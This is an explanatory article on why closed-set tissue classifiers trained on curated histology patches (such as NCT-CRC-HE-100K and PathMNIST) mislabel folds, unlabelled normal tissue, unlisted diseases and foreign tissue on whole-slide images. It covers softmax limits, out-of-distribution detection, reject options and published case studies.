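# Why medical image classifiers trained on tissue patches fail on whole slides, and how they can detect or refuse unfamiliar tissue

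## Whole slides, curated patches and unfamiliar tissue

Pathologists diagnose most solid cancers by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. Many laboratories now also scan entire slides, producing whole-slide images (WSIs) that software can analyse. One common kind of software, the tissue classifier, takes a small square of the image, called a patch, and labels it with a tissue type, such as tumour, muscle or fat.

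Most tissue classifiers learn from patches that experts chose because each shows one tissue clearly. They are also closed-set classifiers, which assign every input one label from a fixed list. A whole slide contains much that is not on the list, such as folds, pooled blood, borders between tissues and tissue types that nobody labelled, and the classifier labels all of it anyway. These errors are easy to miss because a fold labelled "tumour" looks the same in the output as a real tumour. Researchers have developed methods that measure how unfamiliar an input is, and classifiers that can withhold a label.

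### From glass slide to tissue map

Before scanning, a technician usually fixes the tissue in formalin, embeds it in paraffin wax, cuts a slice a few micrometres thick, lays it on glass and stains it with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. The slice can fold or tear during preparation, the stain can leave residue, and the scanner can lose focus over part of the slide.

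*Overcoming the limitations of patch-based learning to detect cancer* (Ciga, Xu and colleagues, 2020) mentions scanned slides of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, while convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers at the time, work best on images of about 224 by 224. Software therefore discards the empty glass and cuts the rest into a grid of patches. A slide that large would yield almost 200,000 patches if tissue covered all of it.

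The filter that discards empty glass is crude. Ciga and colleagues, looking for breast cancer that remained after drug treatment, set limits on hue, saturation and brightness and kept every patch in which at least a quarter of the area passed. Creases and ink can get through such a filter. The classifier then labels the patches one at a time. Neighbouring patches may overlap. If a 512-pixel window moves 256 pixels at a time, each point away from the slide's edge falls into four windows, and averaging the four outputs brings in some of the surrounding context. Kather, Krisam and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting survival from colorectal cancer histology slides using deep learning*, turned such outputs into maps. They gave each tissue class a colour and mixed the colours at every point according to the network's output for each class, a number between 0 and 1.

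The simplest rule for turning a map into a diagnosis counts a slide as cancerous if any patch is. A classifier that mistakes one healthy patch in a thousand for tumour will raise about 20 false alarms on 20,000 healthy patches, and one is enough to make a healthy slide count as cancerous. Multiple instance learning (MIL) replaces the rule with a trained stage. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which a network turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image, and a second stage combines the embeddings into one representation of the slide. Training then needs only slide labels, but a slide can be labelled correctly even when some of its patches are not. Ciga and colleagues point out that if a slide does contain cancer, a false detection elsewhere on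 it doesn't count against a slide-level classifier.

### A curated patch set: NCT-CRC-HE-100K and PathMNIST

Kather and colleagues trained their network on a set they made themselves, NCT-CRC-HE-100K, which many later studies reuse. They outlined regions of "pure textures" by hand in 86 H&E slides of human cancer tissue and cut 100,000 non-overlapping patches from inside the outlines. Each patch is 224 pixels wide at 0.5 micrometres per pixel, so it shows a square of tissue 112 micrometres across. The method came from a smaller set of 5,000 images in eight tissue types, which Kather, Weis and colleagues (2016) had presented in *Multi-class texture analysis in colorectal cancer histology*.

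The nine classes are adipose tissue (fat), background, debris, lymphocytes (a type of immune cell), mucus, smooth muscle, normal colon mucosa (the bowel's inner lining), cancer-associated stroma (the connective tissue around a tumour) and the epithelium of colorectal adenocarcinoma, meaning the tumour cells themselves. The slides came from a tissue bank in Heidelberg and a pathology archive in Mannheim. According to the dataset's own page, *100,000 histological images of human colorectal cancer and healthy tissue* (2018), the tumour tissue includes liver metastases, and the makers added normal tissue from stomach operations to increase variety. They also shifted the colours of all patches towards a common standard, because slight differences in red and blue had biased the classifier. (Later critics found faults in the colour processing and in the compression of the files.)

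A separate test set, CRC-VAL-HE-7K, holds 7,180 patches from 25 other slides. The 2019 paper gives the number of patients as 25, while the dataset page lists 50. Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, reconcile these figures by describing the set as 25 slides with tissue from 50 patients. None of the patients appears in the training set. Kather and colleagues' best network correctly labelled 98.7% of patches in a held-back part of the 100,000 and 94.3% in the separate test set. Its mistakes were mostly between muscle and stroma, which are both fibrous, and between lymphocytes and debris.

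Many machine-learning researchers know these images as PathMNIST, part of *MedMNIST v2*, a collection of small medical image sets for quick experiments. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) shrank every patch from 224 to 28 pixels a side and set the fixed split below.

| Part of PathMNIST | Taken from | Patches | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | NCT-CRC-HE-100K | 89,996 | 86 |
| Validation | NCT-CRC-HE-100K | 10,004 | the same 86 |
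| Test | CRC-VAL-HE-7K | 7,180 | 25 others |

In the 28-pixel images, each pixel covers 4 micrometres, so a cell nucleus is only about two pixels across and much of the detail a pathologist would look at is lost. Later releases at 64 and 224 pixels avoid this.

The split also inflates classifiers' validation scores. Yang and colleagues divided the 100,000 patches at random rather than by slide, so every slide that supplies training patches also supplies validation patches, with the same stain and scanner. Sinhal and colleagues trained an ordinary 18-layer network that reached 99.7% on the validation patches, a figure they consider inflated for this reason. They also correct the claim that the test patches come from "a different clinical center". The test tissue comes from the Heidelberg bank, which also supplied part of the training tissue. It comes from different patients, was collected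 in a different period, and was stained and scanned in a different batch.

### What a grid picks up and a patch set leaves out

Ciga and colleagues call the underlying problem "data curation bias". The same experts, or people following the same instructions, usually collect both the training and test patches, so the two sets have the same classes in roughly the same proportions, and a good test score reflects those choices. In the breast cancer set they used, 71% of the training patches contained tumour. They list other things a slide can contain, including creases, blurred regions, ink and stain residue, red blood cells, histiocytes (scavenging immune cells) and adenosis (a harmless overgrowth of breast glands). They argue that nobody can label every form of "not cancer".

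Curation can continue after training. For their survival analysis, Kather and colleagues applied the network to tissue from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. They first excluded slides with folds, tears or other artefacts, then cut out artefact-free regions of 1,500 by 1,500 pixels by hand. This selection was reasonable for a study of survival, and they disclosed it, but it makes the survival result weak evidence of how the network would perform unattended on whole slides, artefacts included. They also show colour maps of two whole slides and describe them as matching human perception, but report no patch-by-patch accuracy for them.

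A non-characteristic region is a part of a slide that does not clearly show any of the trained classes, so which regions qualify depends on the class list. A patch of debris is characteristic in NCT-CRC-HE-100K, where debris is a trained class, but would be non-characteristic in a dataset whose only classes are tumour, stroma and fat. Four kinds of region fit the definition, and they need different treatment.

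Slide handling and scanning introduce artefacts such as folds, tears, ink, stain residue and loss of focus. These artefacts have no diagnostic meaning, but they may obscure tissue needed for the diagnosis.

Mixed or border patches contain two or more tissues. They are unavoidable, since grid lines don't follow tissue boundaries and a layer thinner than 112 micrometres can never fill a patch of that width. Kather and colleagues discuss a patch that resembles stroma at 30% and tumour at 70%, and they count the network's ability to express such a mixture as a strength. The scores may reflect a real mixture, but a patch of pure tumour that looks slightly fibrous could produce the same ones.

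Unlabelled normal tissue is healthy and often common, but it has no class of its own. A bowel slide, for instance, contains nerves and blood vessels, which are not among the nine classes. *HistoROI*, a quality-control classifier presented in *Efficient Quality Control of Whole Slide Pathology Images with Human-in-the-loop Training* (2024), addresses this by including classes for regions that don't fit elsewhere. It sorts slide regions into epithelium, stroma, lymphocytes and adipose tissue, and puts the rest into artefacts or "miscellaneous".

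Disease that is missing from the training data is the rarest kind of unfamiliar tissue and the most dangerous to mislabel. Many breast datasets lack borderline lesions and the rarer carcinomas because such cases are scarce or hard to annotate, as Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024) note in *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* A classifier trained on such a dataset will label a rare cancer as a common one or as benign.

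### Semantic and covariate shift

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same kind of data as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. An OOD input may show covariate shift, where the image looks different because of a different stain, scanner or laboratory but one of the trained labels is still correct, or semantic shift, where no trained label is correct. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, add contextual shift for inputs of the wrong type, such as a chest CT given to an X-ray classifier.

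Oh and colleagues argue that a system should always flag semantic shift, because it has no correct label to give, but should flag covariate shift only when the classifier gets the label wrong. If a classifier still labels slides correctly despite a new hospital's stain, a detector that rejects every slide from that hospital would discard correct results. Hong and colleagues define detection more broadly, as finding inputs that deviate far from the training data in any of the three ways, though they too would rather have a model withstand slight covariate shifts than reject them.

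For a classifier that names tissues, failures on untrained diseases and unlabelled normal tissue are semantic. Failures on artefacts are only sometimes semantic, because a slightly blurred tumour is still a tumour, but a heavy fold may leave nothing identifiable. A patch on the border between two trained tissues contains nothing new, yet has no single right label. Whether a failure is semantic also depends on the classifier's task. In the two-class task of Ciga and colleagues, cancer or no cancer, a smear of ink has a correct label, "no cancer", but the training set contained too few examples of it. Longer lists of tissues have no such catch-all label, so the failure is mainly semantic.

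The 94.3% on CRC-VAL-HE-7K therefore does not resolve the main problem. The test set contains the same nine classes as the training set, again as clean patches, so it can measure some covariate shift but no semantic shift. Oh and colleagues test for semantic shift by withholding classes from training. In one of their three splits, the unknowns are fat, lymphocytes and normal mucosa. Fat is easy to detect as unknown because it looks like nothing else in the set, while muscle is hard because it closely resembles stroma. Withholding classes leaves no dispute about which patches are unknown, but those patches are still pure textures picked by experts. They can stand in for unlabelled tissue but hardly for a fold or a border.

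### Scores, thresholds and abstention

A detector computes an OOD score *s*(*x*) for each input *x* and compares it with a threshold *τ*. Kahya and colleagues use high scores for familiar inputs, so their detector flags *x* as OOD if *s*(*x*) < *τ*. With a threshold of 0.60, a patch scoring 0.72 passes and one scoring 0.41 is flagged. Hong and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which a high score means unfamiliar.

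Developers usually choose *τ* from familiar data alone, because nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar input in advance. The common choice keeps 95% of familiar inputs. Suppose a test contains 1,000 familiar and 200 unfamiliar patches, and *τ* lets through 950 of the familiar ones. If 60 of the unfamiliar patches pass too, FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs still accepted at this setting, is 60/200, or 30%. Lower is better. (Some authors treat the unfamiliar inputs as the positive class. FPR95 can then mean the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, which is a different number.)

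AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn familiar input scores higher than a randomly drawn unfamiliar one. The 1,000 and 200 patches form 200,000 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar patch. If the score ranks 180,000 of them correctly, the AUROC is 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

With abstention, also called the reject option, the classifier gives no label to a patch that scores below the threshold and passes it to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs that still receive a label. In the example, the classifier labels 950 + 60 = 1,010 of 1,200 patches, a coverage of 84%, and a person receives the other 190. Suppose the classifier would have labelled 940 of the 1,000 familiar patches correctly without abstention, and 920 of those 940 pass the threshold. Abstention then raises the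 share of labels that are correct from 78% (940 of 1,200) to 91% (920 of 1,010), but it also sends 50 familiar patches for review.

The number of wrong labels on a slide depends on how common unfamiliar tissue is, but AUROC and FPR95 do not. If half of a slide's 20,000 patches are unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR95 of 30% will miss 3,000 of them, and any label the classifier gives those patches will be wrong. On a curated test set with only a handful of unfamiliar patches, the same detector would miss at most a few and look nearly harmless.

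AUROC can also measure how well a score separates a classifier's correct answers from its wrong ones. Sinhal and colleagues asked MedGemma, an open medical model that reads images and answers in text, to state its confidence along with each tissue label. It gave the same confidence value for 96% of patches, and the AUROC for correct against incorrect answers was 0.499 on the PathMNIST validation patches, so sending the least confident answers to a specialist would have caught errors no better than choosing patches at random. Oh and colleagues advise against comparing classifiers by this use of AUROC because the value shifts with each classifier's accuracy, but they use AUROC without reservation to measure how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar tissue.

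## Why a classifier with a fixed list of classes labels tissue it has never seen

A tissue classifier's confidence usually comes from the softmax, the formula in its last step. The softmax converts the network's raw score for each class into numbers that look like probabilities. The largest number only shows how the winning class compares with the others on the list, not how well the patch fits that class.

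### What the softmax compares

Take the nine classes of NCT-CRC-HE-100K and call their raw scores *a*₁ to *a*₉. The output for class *k* is

*p*ₖ = exp(*a*ₖ) / (exp(*a*₁) + exp(*a*₂) + … + exp(*a*₉)).

The nine outputs share a denominator equal to the sum of their numerators, so they always sum to one, leaving nothing for "none of these". The largest output is always at least 1/9, and the classifier gives the patch that class's label.

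The formula also discards the overall level of the scores. If a classifier with three classes scores a patch 5 for tumour, 2 for muscle and 1 for stroma, the outputs are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. A second patch that fits all three classes far worse, with scores of −5, −8 and −9, gets the same outputs, because subtracting 10 from every score divides the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The usual training loss depends only on the output for the correct class, so training does not directly fix the level of the raw scores.

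*Recognition Awareness* (2021) treats a softmax output as a class probability that holds only if the input belongs to one of the known classes. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) make a similar point in *Generalized ODIN*. The probability that a patch is familiar and shows muscle is the probability that it is familiar, multiplied by the probability that it shows muscle given that it is familiar. If the softmax gives a patch of nerve 0.93 for muscle, and there is a 0.1 chance that such a patch is familiar, the probability that it is familiar and shows muscle is 0.093. The softmax gives only the 0.93. Hsu and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to learn the probability that a patch is familiar without unfamiliar examples.

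Softmax confidence still carries some information about familiarity. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that the largest softmax output was misleading when read literally as a probability, but ranked familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones better than chance. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee this ranking. According to *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), a softmax layer on its own can learn to give low confidence where classes overlap, but its confidence doesn't drop for inputs far from the training data. Any such drop has to come from the layers before it.

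### ReLU networks far from the training data

In one widely used type of network, those layers can make confidence rise instead. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analyzes networks built on the ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negatives with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every raw score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

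If an input is multiplied by a growing factor *α*, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, every raw score changes at a constant rate as *α* grows, and the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others increases without limit. With two classes, if one score exceeds the other by 0.4*α* − 3, the classifier's confidence in the higher-scoring class is 73% at *α* = 10, 99.3% at *α* = 20 and 99.99% at *α* = 30.

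The theorem has four conditions:

- The network must be piecewise affine, as described above. This covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU, along with average and max pooling. It does not cover transformers.
- No two classes may have identical weights in the region where the input ends up. Hein and colleagues consider a violation hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.
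- The result holds for almost every direction, so there can be exceptions.
- The inputs must be able to grow without limit.

Images violate the last condition because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, so the theorem does not directly apply to a fold or a pool of blood. To test whether the effect still occurs in images, they scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. Ordinary networks trained on four standard image sets of digits and everyday objects were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of these images.

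Those images came from a deliberate search for high confidence. Images from other datasets are closer to what a classifier might be given by accident, and the results on them were less extreme. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, all of which it was bound to mislabel. That gap is too small to be of much use, since a threshold that kept 95% of the familiar images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

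Hein and colleagues then trained networks to assign equal probability to every class when shown noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. Average confidence on ordinary noise fell from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. Average confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 but show different subjects. Unlabelled tissue shares its stain and much of its texture with the trained classes, so the CIFAR-100 result is probably the better guide to how this training would work on a slide.

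The overconfidence depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from stored training points, assign every class nearly the same probability when an input is far from all of those points. Learning vector quantisation likewise compares inputs with stored points and can refuse an input that is too far from all of them.

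### Chow's rule and the two reasons to refuse

A confidence threshold has a sound but limited theoretical basis, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a correct label and *c* for a refusal. If the most probable class has probability *p*, the average penalty for labelling the patch is 1 − *p*. Chow's rule, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets it out, is to refuse when *p* ≤ 1 − *c*. If the penalty for sending a patch to a pathologist is a fifth of the penalty for an error, *c* is 0.2 and the classifier should label only patches with *p* above 0.8.

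If the probabilities are correct, no other rule has a lower average loss. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that the probabilities are usually unknown in real problems, and cites work in which the rule performed poorly when estimates of them were far off.

*Classification with Reject Option* distinguishes two reasons to refuse an input: ambiguity, where more than one known label is plausible, and novelty, where the training set had little or no data like the input. A threshold on the softmax can deal with ambiguity. If a patch lies across a tissue border and gets 0.5 for muscle and 0.45 for stroma, the classifier refuses it.

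The classifier labels the nerve patch as muscle because its score of 0.93 exceeds the 0.8 threshold. Chow's rule would send the patch to a pathologist if applied to the actual probability that it is muscle, which is at most 0.093. At that probability, the expected loss from labelling the patch is at least 0.907, compared with 0.2 for sending it to a pathologist. To apply the rule to unfamiliar tissue, the classifier needs an estimate of how familiar the tissue is, which the softmax does not provide.

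### What a detector can learn from familiar tissue alone

A separate detector could supply that estimate, but developers usually have to train it on familiar patches only. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this can work. In their setting, a method is trained on familiar examples, then tested on a mixture with an unknown share of unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if some method, given enough training data, can get as close as desired to the lowest error its type of model allows. The same method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

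They prove that if any combination is possible, no method can do this, except in the trivial case where the model has no choice about what to accept. The obstacle is overlap, meaning inputs that could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose 10% of familiar patches and 30% of unfamiliar ones are so blurred that nobody can tell them apart. On a slide with 5% unfamiliar tissue, accepting the blurred patches causes errors on 1.5% of all patches, and refusing them causes errors on 9.5%. On a slide with 60% unfamiliar tissue, accepting them causes errors on 18%, and refusing them causes errors on 4%. Accepting them is therefore better on the first slide and refusing them is better on the second, even though the training set is the same for both.

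Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. A training set contains a finite number of points, and unfamiliar inputs may lie in the gaps between them. A detector that accepts inputs in these gaps may accept unfamiliar ones, and one that rejects them will also reject new familiar inputs. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can still be impossible for models of limited capacity, which include ordinary neural networks. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the result to models of any capacity. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, its bound means that no method can guarantee an error rate below 9%, compared with 10% for accepting every input.

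Detection becomes possible under stronger assumptions. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance from all familiar data, a detector can accept only inputs within that distance of a training example. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will wrongly refuse fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection can also work without a fixed gap if the two kinds of data do not overlap and the density of one changes smoothly enough, within known limits.

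Fang and colleagues add that, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a large enough fully connected network can learn to detect unfamiliar ones if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital patches meet this condition, but the number of possible colour patches 224 pixels wide has more than 360,000 digits, and the theorem gives no practical limit on how many training patches a detector would need.

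Much unfamiliar tissue probably resembles familiar tissue, as muscle resembles stroma. Fang and colleagues do not settle when detection can work for such similar inputs. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they prove comparable limits for AUROC. These are worst-case results, so a detector may still do well on the tissue a particular hospital sees. But familiar patches alone cannot show whether it will, because that depends on what the unfamiliar tissue looks like. The theorems would not apply to folds or nerves if the detector were trained on labelled examples of them.

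### How 5% of the unfamiliar patches can swamp a tumour map

The numbers in this example are invented. A slide has 20,000 patches, and the classifier is very good on the kinds of tissue it was trained on.

| Kind of patch | Patches | Share called tumour | Called tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 200 | 95% | 190 |
| Familiar non-tumour | 12,000 | 0.1% | 12 |
| Unfamiliar non-tumour | 7,800 | 5% | 390 |
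| All | 20,000 | | 592 |

Only 190 of the 592 patches that the classifier labels as tumour are tumour, a precision of about 32%. Without the unfamiliar patches, precision would be 190/202, or about 94%. On the 12,200 familiar patches, the classifier confuses tumour with non-tumour 22 times, so its accuracy on a curated test set with the same mix would be 99.8%.

Suppose we add a detector that keeps 95% of familiar patches and 30% of unfamiliar ones (an FPR95 of 30%), and whose decisions do not depend on the classifier's label. It would leave about 181 correct tumour labels, plus false ones on 11 familiar and 117 unfamiliar patches. Precision would rise only to about 58%.

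### From patches to a slide result

Multiple instance learning usually assumes that one positive patch makes a slide positive, as *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) explains. According to *Extreme Learning Machines for Attention-based Multiple Instance Learning in Whole-Slide Image Classification* (2025), the method that combines the patches should therefore respond to a single positive patch but depend as little as possible on the number of patches. False alarms on unfamiliar tissue make it hard to meet both requirements.

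To see why, give every patch called tumour a score of 1 and every other patch a score of 0. The maximum is then 1 if the classifier calls any patch tumour. The mean is the share of patches it calls tumour. An attention-weighted sum gives patch *k* a weight *a*ₖ and adds up the weighted scores. A small network computes a relevance value *e*ₖ for each patch, and the weight is

*a*ₖ = exp(*e*ₖ) / (exp(*e*₁) + exp(*e*₂) + … + exp(*e*ₙ)),

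where *n* is the number of patches. In the table below, a patch called tumour gets 50 times the weight of any other, which is again an invented figure. The healthy slides are the same as the cancerous ones with the 200 tumour patches removed.

| Slide | Called tumour | Maximum | Mean | Attention-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancerous, familiar tissue only | 202 of 12,200 | 1 | 1.7% | 46% |
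| Healthy, familiar tissue only | 12 of 12,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Cancerous, with unfamiliar tissue | 592 of 20,000 | 1 | 3.0% | 60% |
| Healthy, with unfamiliar tissue | 402 of 19,800 | 1 | 2.0% | 51% |

The maximum cannot separate the slides even when all tissue is familiar. If errors were independent, the classifier could make only about one error in 386,000 patches to have a 95% chance of no false alarm on the last slide. Real errors tend to cluster, for instance along a fold, so they would probably affect fewer slides than independent errors would.

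The cancerous slide's mean score is about 17 times the healthy slide's when all tissue is familiar, but only about 1.5 times when unfamiliar tissue is present. A healthy slide can even score higher than the cancerous one. With 12,000 unfamiliar and 8,000 familiar patches, it would have 608 false alarms and a mean of 3.04%, compared with 2.96% for the cancerous slide. Ilse and colleagues (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, reject averaging patch scores but think averaging embeddings can work.

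Attention separates the slides well when all tissue is familiar, at 46% against 5%, but the gap shrinks to 60% against 51% once unfamiliar tissue is present. The attention weights also come from a softmax, taken over patches instead of classes. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) also notes that these weights sum to one, so some patches must receive weight even on a slide with no tumour. If a fold looks more relevant than the other patches, it receives most of the weight.

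Attention models usually combine patch embeddings using weights learned from slide labels, so they don't necessarily repeat a patch classifier's mistakes. If tissue folds are equally common on healthy and cancerous training slides, folds do not help predict the label, and the model can learn to give them little weight. It cannot learn this for tissue that appears on none of the training slides.

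## What patch-trained classifiers do on whole slides, and what adding the missing tissue changes

The tumour counts in the previous section were invented, but researchers have reported the same kinds of error on real slides. Most of this work dates from before 2025 and used convolutional networks, so its error rates are out of date. The cause still applies to newer networks with a fixed list of labels, because they must assign one of those labels to every patch.

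### Brain tumours missing from the class list

Faust, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing histopathologic deep learning classification and anomaly detection*, trained a network to sort tissue from brain surgery into 13 classes. Five were common tumours: gliomas, meningiomas, schwannomas, lymphomas and metastases from cancers elsewhere in the body. The other eight covered most of the remaining material on such slides: three kinds of normal brain tissue, the dura (the brain's tough outer covering), dead tissue, blood, surgical material and empty glass. The patches were about half a millimetre wide, more than four times the width of those in NCT-CRC-HE-100K, and the network labelled 94.8% of held-back patches correctly.

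Faust and colleagues then ran the network on 180 new slides from 61 cases. They picked the slides at random from their hospital's work, and 20 of them showed conditions not on the class list. To diagnose a slide, their software kept the patches with a tumour probability above 85% and averaged the network's outputs over them. It gave no diagnosis if fewer than 15 patches qualified. Of the 147 slides with enough patches, it misdiagnosed 23 (16%).

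| Condition not on the class list | Slides | Cases | Slides that passed the filter | Slides given a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemangioblastoma (a tumour rich in blood vessels) | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Radiation necrosis (tissue killed by radiotherapy) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Focal cortical dysplasia (malformed brain tissue) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cartilage | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Epidermoid cyst | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

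Once the seven misdiagnosed slides had passed the filter, a wrong diagnosis was inevitable because no correct label existed. The other 13 slides did not pass because the network classified too few of their patches as tumour. The eight background classes prevented wrong diagnoses on these slides, even though those classes contained no examples of cartilage or cysts. The same classes did not prevent wrong diagnoses when the slide showed a real tumour of an unlisted type.

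Unlisted conditions caused 7 of the 23 errors, or 30%. Faust and colleagues write that they made up 5% of errors, but by their own counts 5% is the share of all slides. The seven slides came from only three cases, so the share of errors could easily differ at another hospital.

Most of the other errors involved tumours that were on the list but looked unusual. The network labelled a gliosarcoma, a rare glioma with spindle-shaped cells, as a meningioma, which more often has such cells. On another slide, which contained a small metastasis, it mistook a densely packed layer of normal cerebellum for a glioma. When Faust and colleagues lowered the minimum from 15 patches to 5, the error rate rose to 20%.

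They also tried a way for the same network to withhold a diagnosis. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map with similar items close together. The map showed several hundred training patches from each class, along with up to 100 suspicious patches from the new slide. A new patch received a label only if at least 85% of its 25 nearest neighbours on the map belonged to one class. Otherwise it counted as an outlier. A statistical test on the counts then gave the slide one diagnosis, a shortlist or "undefined".

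With this rule, the network diagnosed 100 slides correctly and 6 wrongly, and gave no single diagnosis for 41, including all seven with unlisted conditions. It made 17 fewer errors than the softmax, but also 24 fewer correct diagnoses. The result depends heavily on the map. When Faust and colleagues replaced t-SNE with principal component analysis, a simpler method that leaves little space between classes, the network gave a shortlist for 71% of slides and a correct diagnosis for only 13%.

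### Blood vessels, bubbles and tissue from another patient

Chen, Parreno-Centeno and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with common structures in normal breast tissue. In *Normal breast tissue (NBT)-classifiers*, they trained convolutional networks on 32 slides from two institutions to recognise three classes: epithelium (the cells that line the milk ducts and lobules), stroma and fat. On annotated patches from 38 slides from three other institutions, the AUROC for telling each tissue from the other two was between 0.98 and 1.00. On whole slides, however, the networks classified artefacts, dead tissue and blood vessels as epithelium. Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to the annotations, which covered only some of the tissue types.

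Chen and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so their study doesn't show how serious the problem is. Their software uses epithelium to find lobules, so it could count a vessel labelled as epithelium as a lobule.

Chen and colleagues' networks gave a top probability above 0.99 for 84% of the annotated test patches. On an example slide, the patches below 0.99 lay mostly at borders between tissues and inside large lobules, where epithelium and stroma mix. This is the kind of ambiguity that softmax probabilities can represent. The paper does not report the networks' confidence on vessels or artefacts.

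Some errors on whole slides begin before the classifier receives a patch. *Detection of malignancy in whole slide images of endometrial cancer biopsies* (Fell, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2023) used 2,909 slides of tissue from the lining of the womb. One network labelled patches as malignant or "other or benign", and a second model used the resulting map to classify the slide. On the test slides, 87.6% of patch labels were correct, and the second model correctly classified 259 of 268 malignant slides.

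Fell and colleagues took their training patches from all the tissue on the slides, not from hand-picked clear examples. Pathologists gave each slide an overall label and outlined only the parts that differed from it. The study therefore does not test curation, but the researchers did look for the cause of each of the 15 missed cancers in the validation and test sets combined.

In five cases they mainly blame the steps that prepare the patches. A filter meant to remove blood and mucus also removed pale but genuine tissue. On another slide, the software mistook a dark area of background and the edge of the slide for tissue. Because the real tissue was in small fragments, these false regions were among the largest on the map, and the slide model based its answer on them. On a third slide, the tissue fragments were so small that most patches containing them were mainly background, so the software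 discarded those patches.

The patch network may have caused the other ten cases. It was wrong about most of the tissue in five of them and undecided in the other five. On one slide where it was undecided, the slide model gave "other or benign" a probability of 0.456 and "malignant" 0.455.

A tissue type could belong to one of the model's classes and still have few training examples. The malignant class included sarcomas, which start in muscle or connective tissue, but only 11 of the 401 malignant training slides showed one. The final model missed 2 of the 8 sarcomas in the test set and 3 of the 162 adenocarcinomas, the most common type. Eight slides are too few for a reliable rate, but one would expect the model to miss a larger share of a cancer that was rare in its training data.

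Fell and colleagues also measured the effect of patches that contain only a sliver of tissue. They first counted a patch as tissue if any part of it was, then required tissue to take up more of the patch than background or blood did. With patches 128 micrometres wide, the stricter rule raised the share of validation slides classified correctly from 85.2% to 90.8%, and the share of malignant slides recognised from 89.8% to 92.1%. The rule helped overall, even though it discarded the small fragments on the slide described above.

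Slides can also carry tissue from another person, carried over on an instrument or floating from one sample to another in a water bath. In the preprint *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023) cite work that found such contamination on up to 3% of slides, with an average size of about one square millimetre. Pathologists learn to recognise and ignore it, and the team tested whether slide models do too.

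They trained four attention-based models, three on placenta and one on prostate biopsies. They then added patches of foreign tissue to the test slides without removing any of the patient's own, so any new error had to come from the added patches. One placenta model detected decidual arteriopathy, a disease of the small arteries that supply the placenta, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on diseased and healthy cases) of 0.74. This fell to 0.69 with one prostate patch for every 100 placenta patches, and almost to chance with ten.

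The type of error depended on which foreign tissue was added. Small bowel, fallopian tube and bladder made this model detect disease where there was none, while blood, umbilical cord and prostate made it miss disease. In a second model, which estimates the length of a pregnancy, bladder raised the average error from under 1.7 weeks to 2.37 weeks. (The results section gives the amount added as five patches per 100, but the abstract gives ten.) Added blood made a third model detect clots in normal placentas.

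The prostate model had the most alarming result. When Irmakci and colleagues added bladder patches that had received high attention, covering only 0.033 square millimetres in total, to cancer-free biopsies, the model called 97% of the biopsies cancerous. This is a worst case, because they chose the patches for their effect. The bladder slide also showed a low-grade tumour, so the model was reacting to abnormal tissue, though not to prostate cancer. Each kind of foreign tissue came from a single slide, and another bladder slide might have caused fewer false positives.

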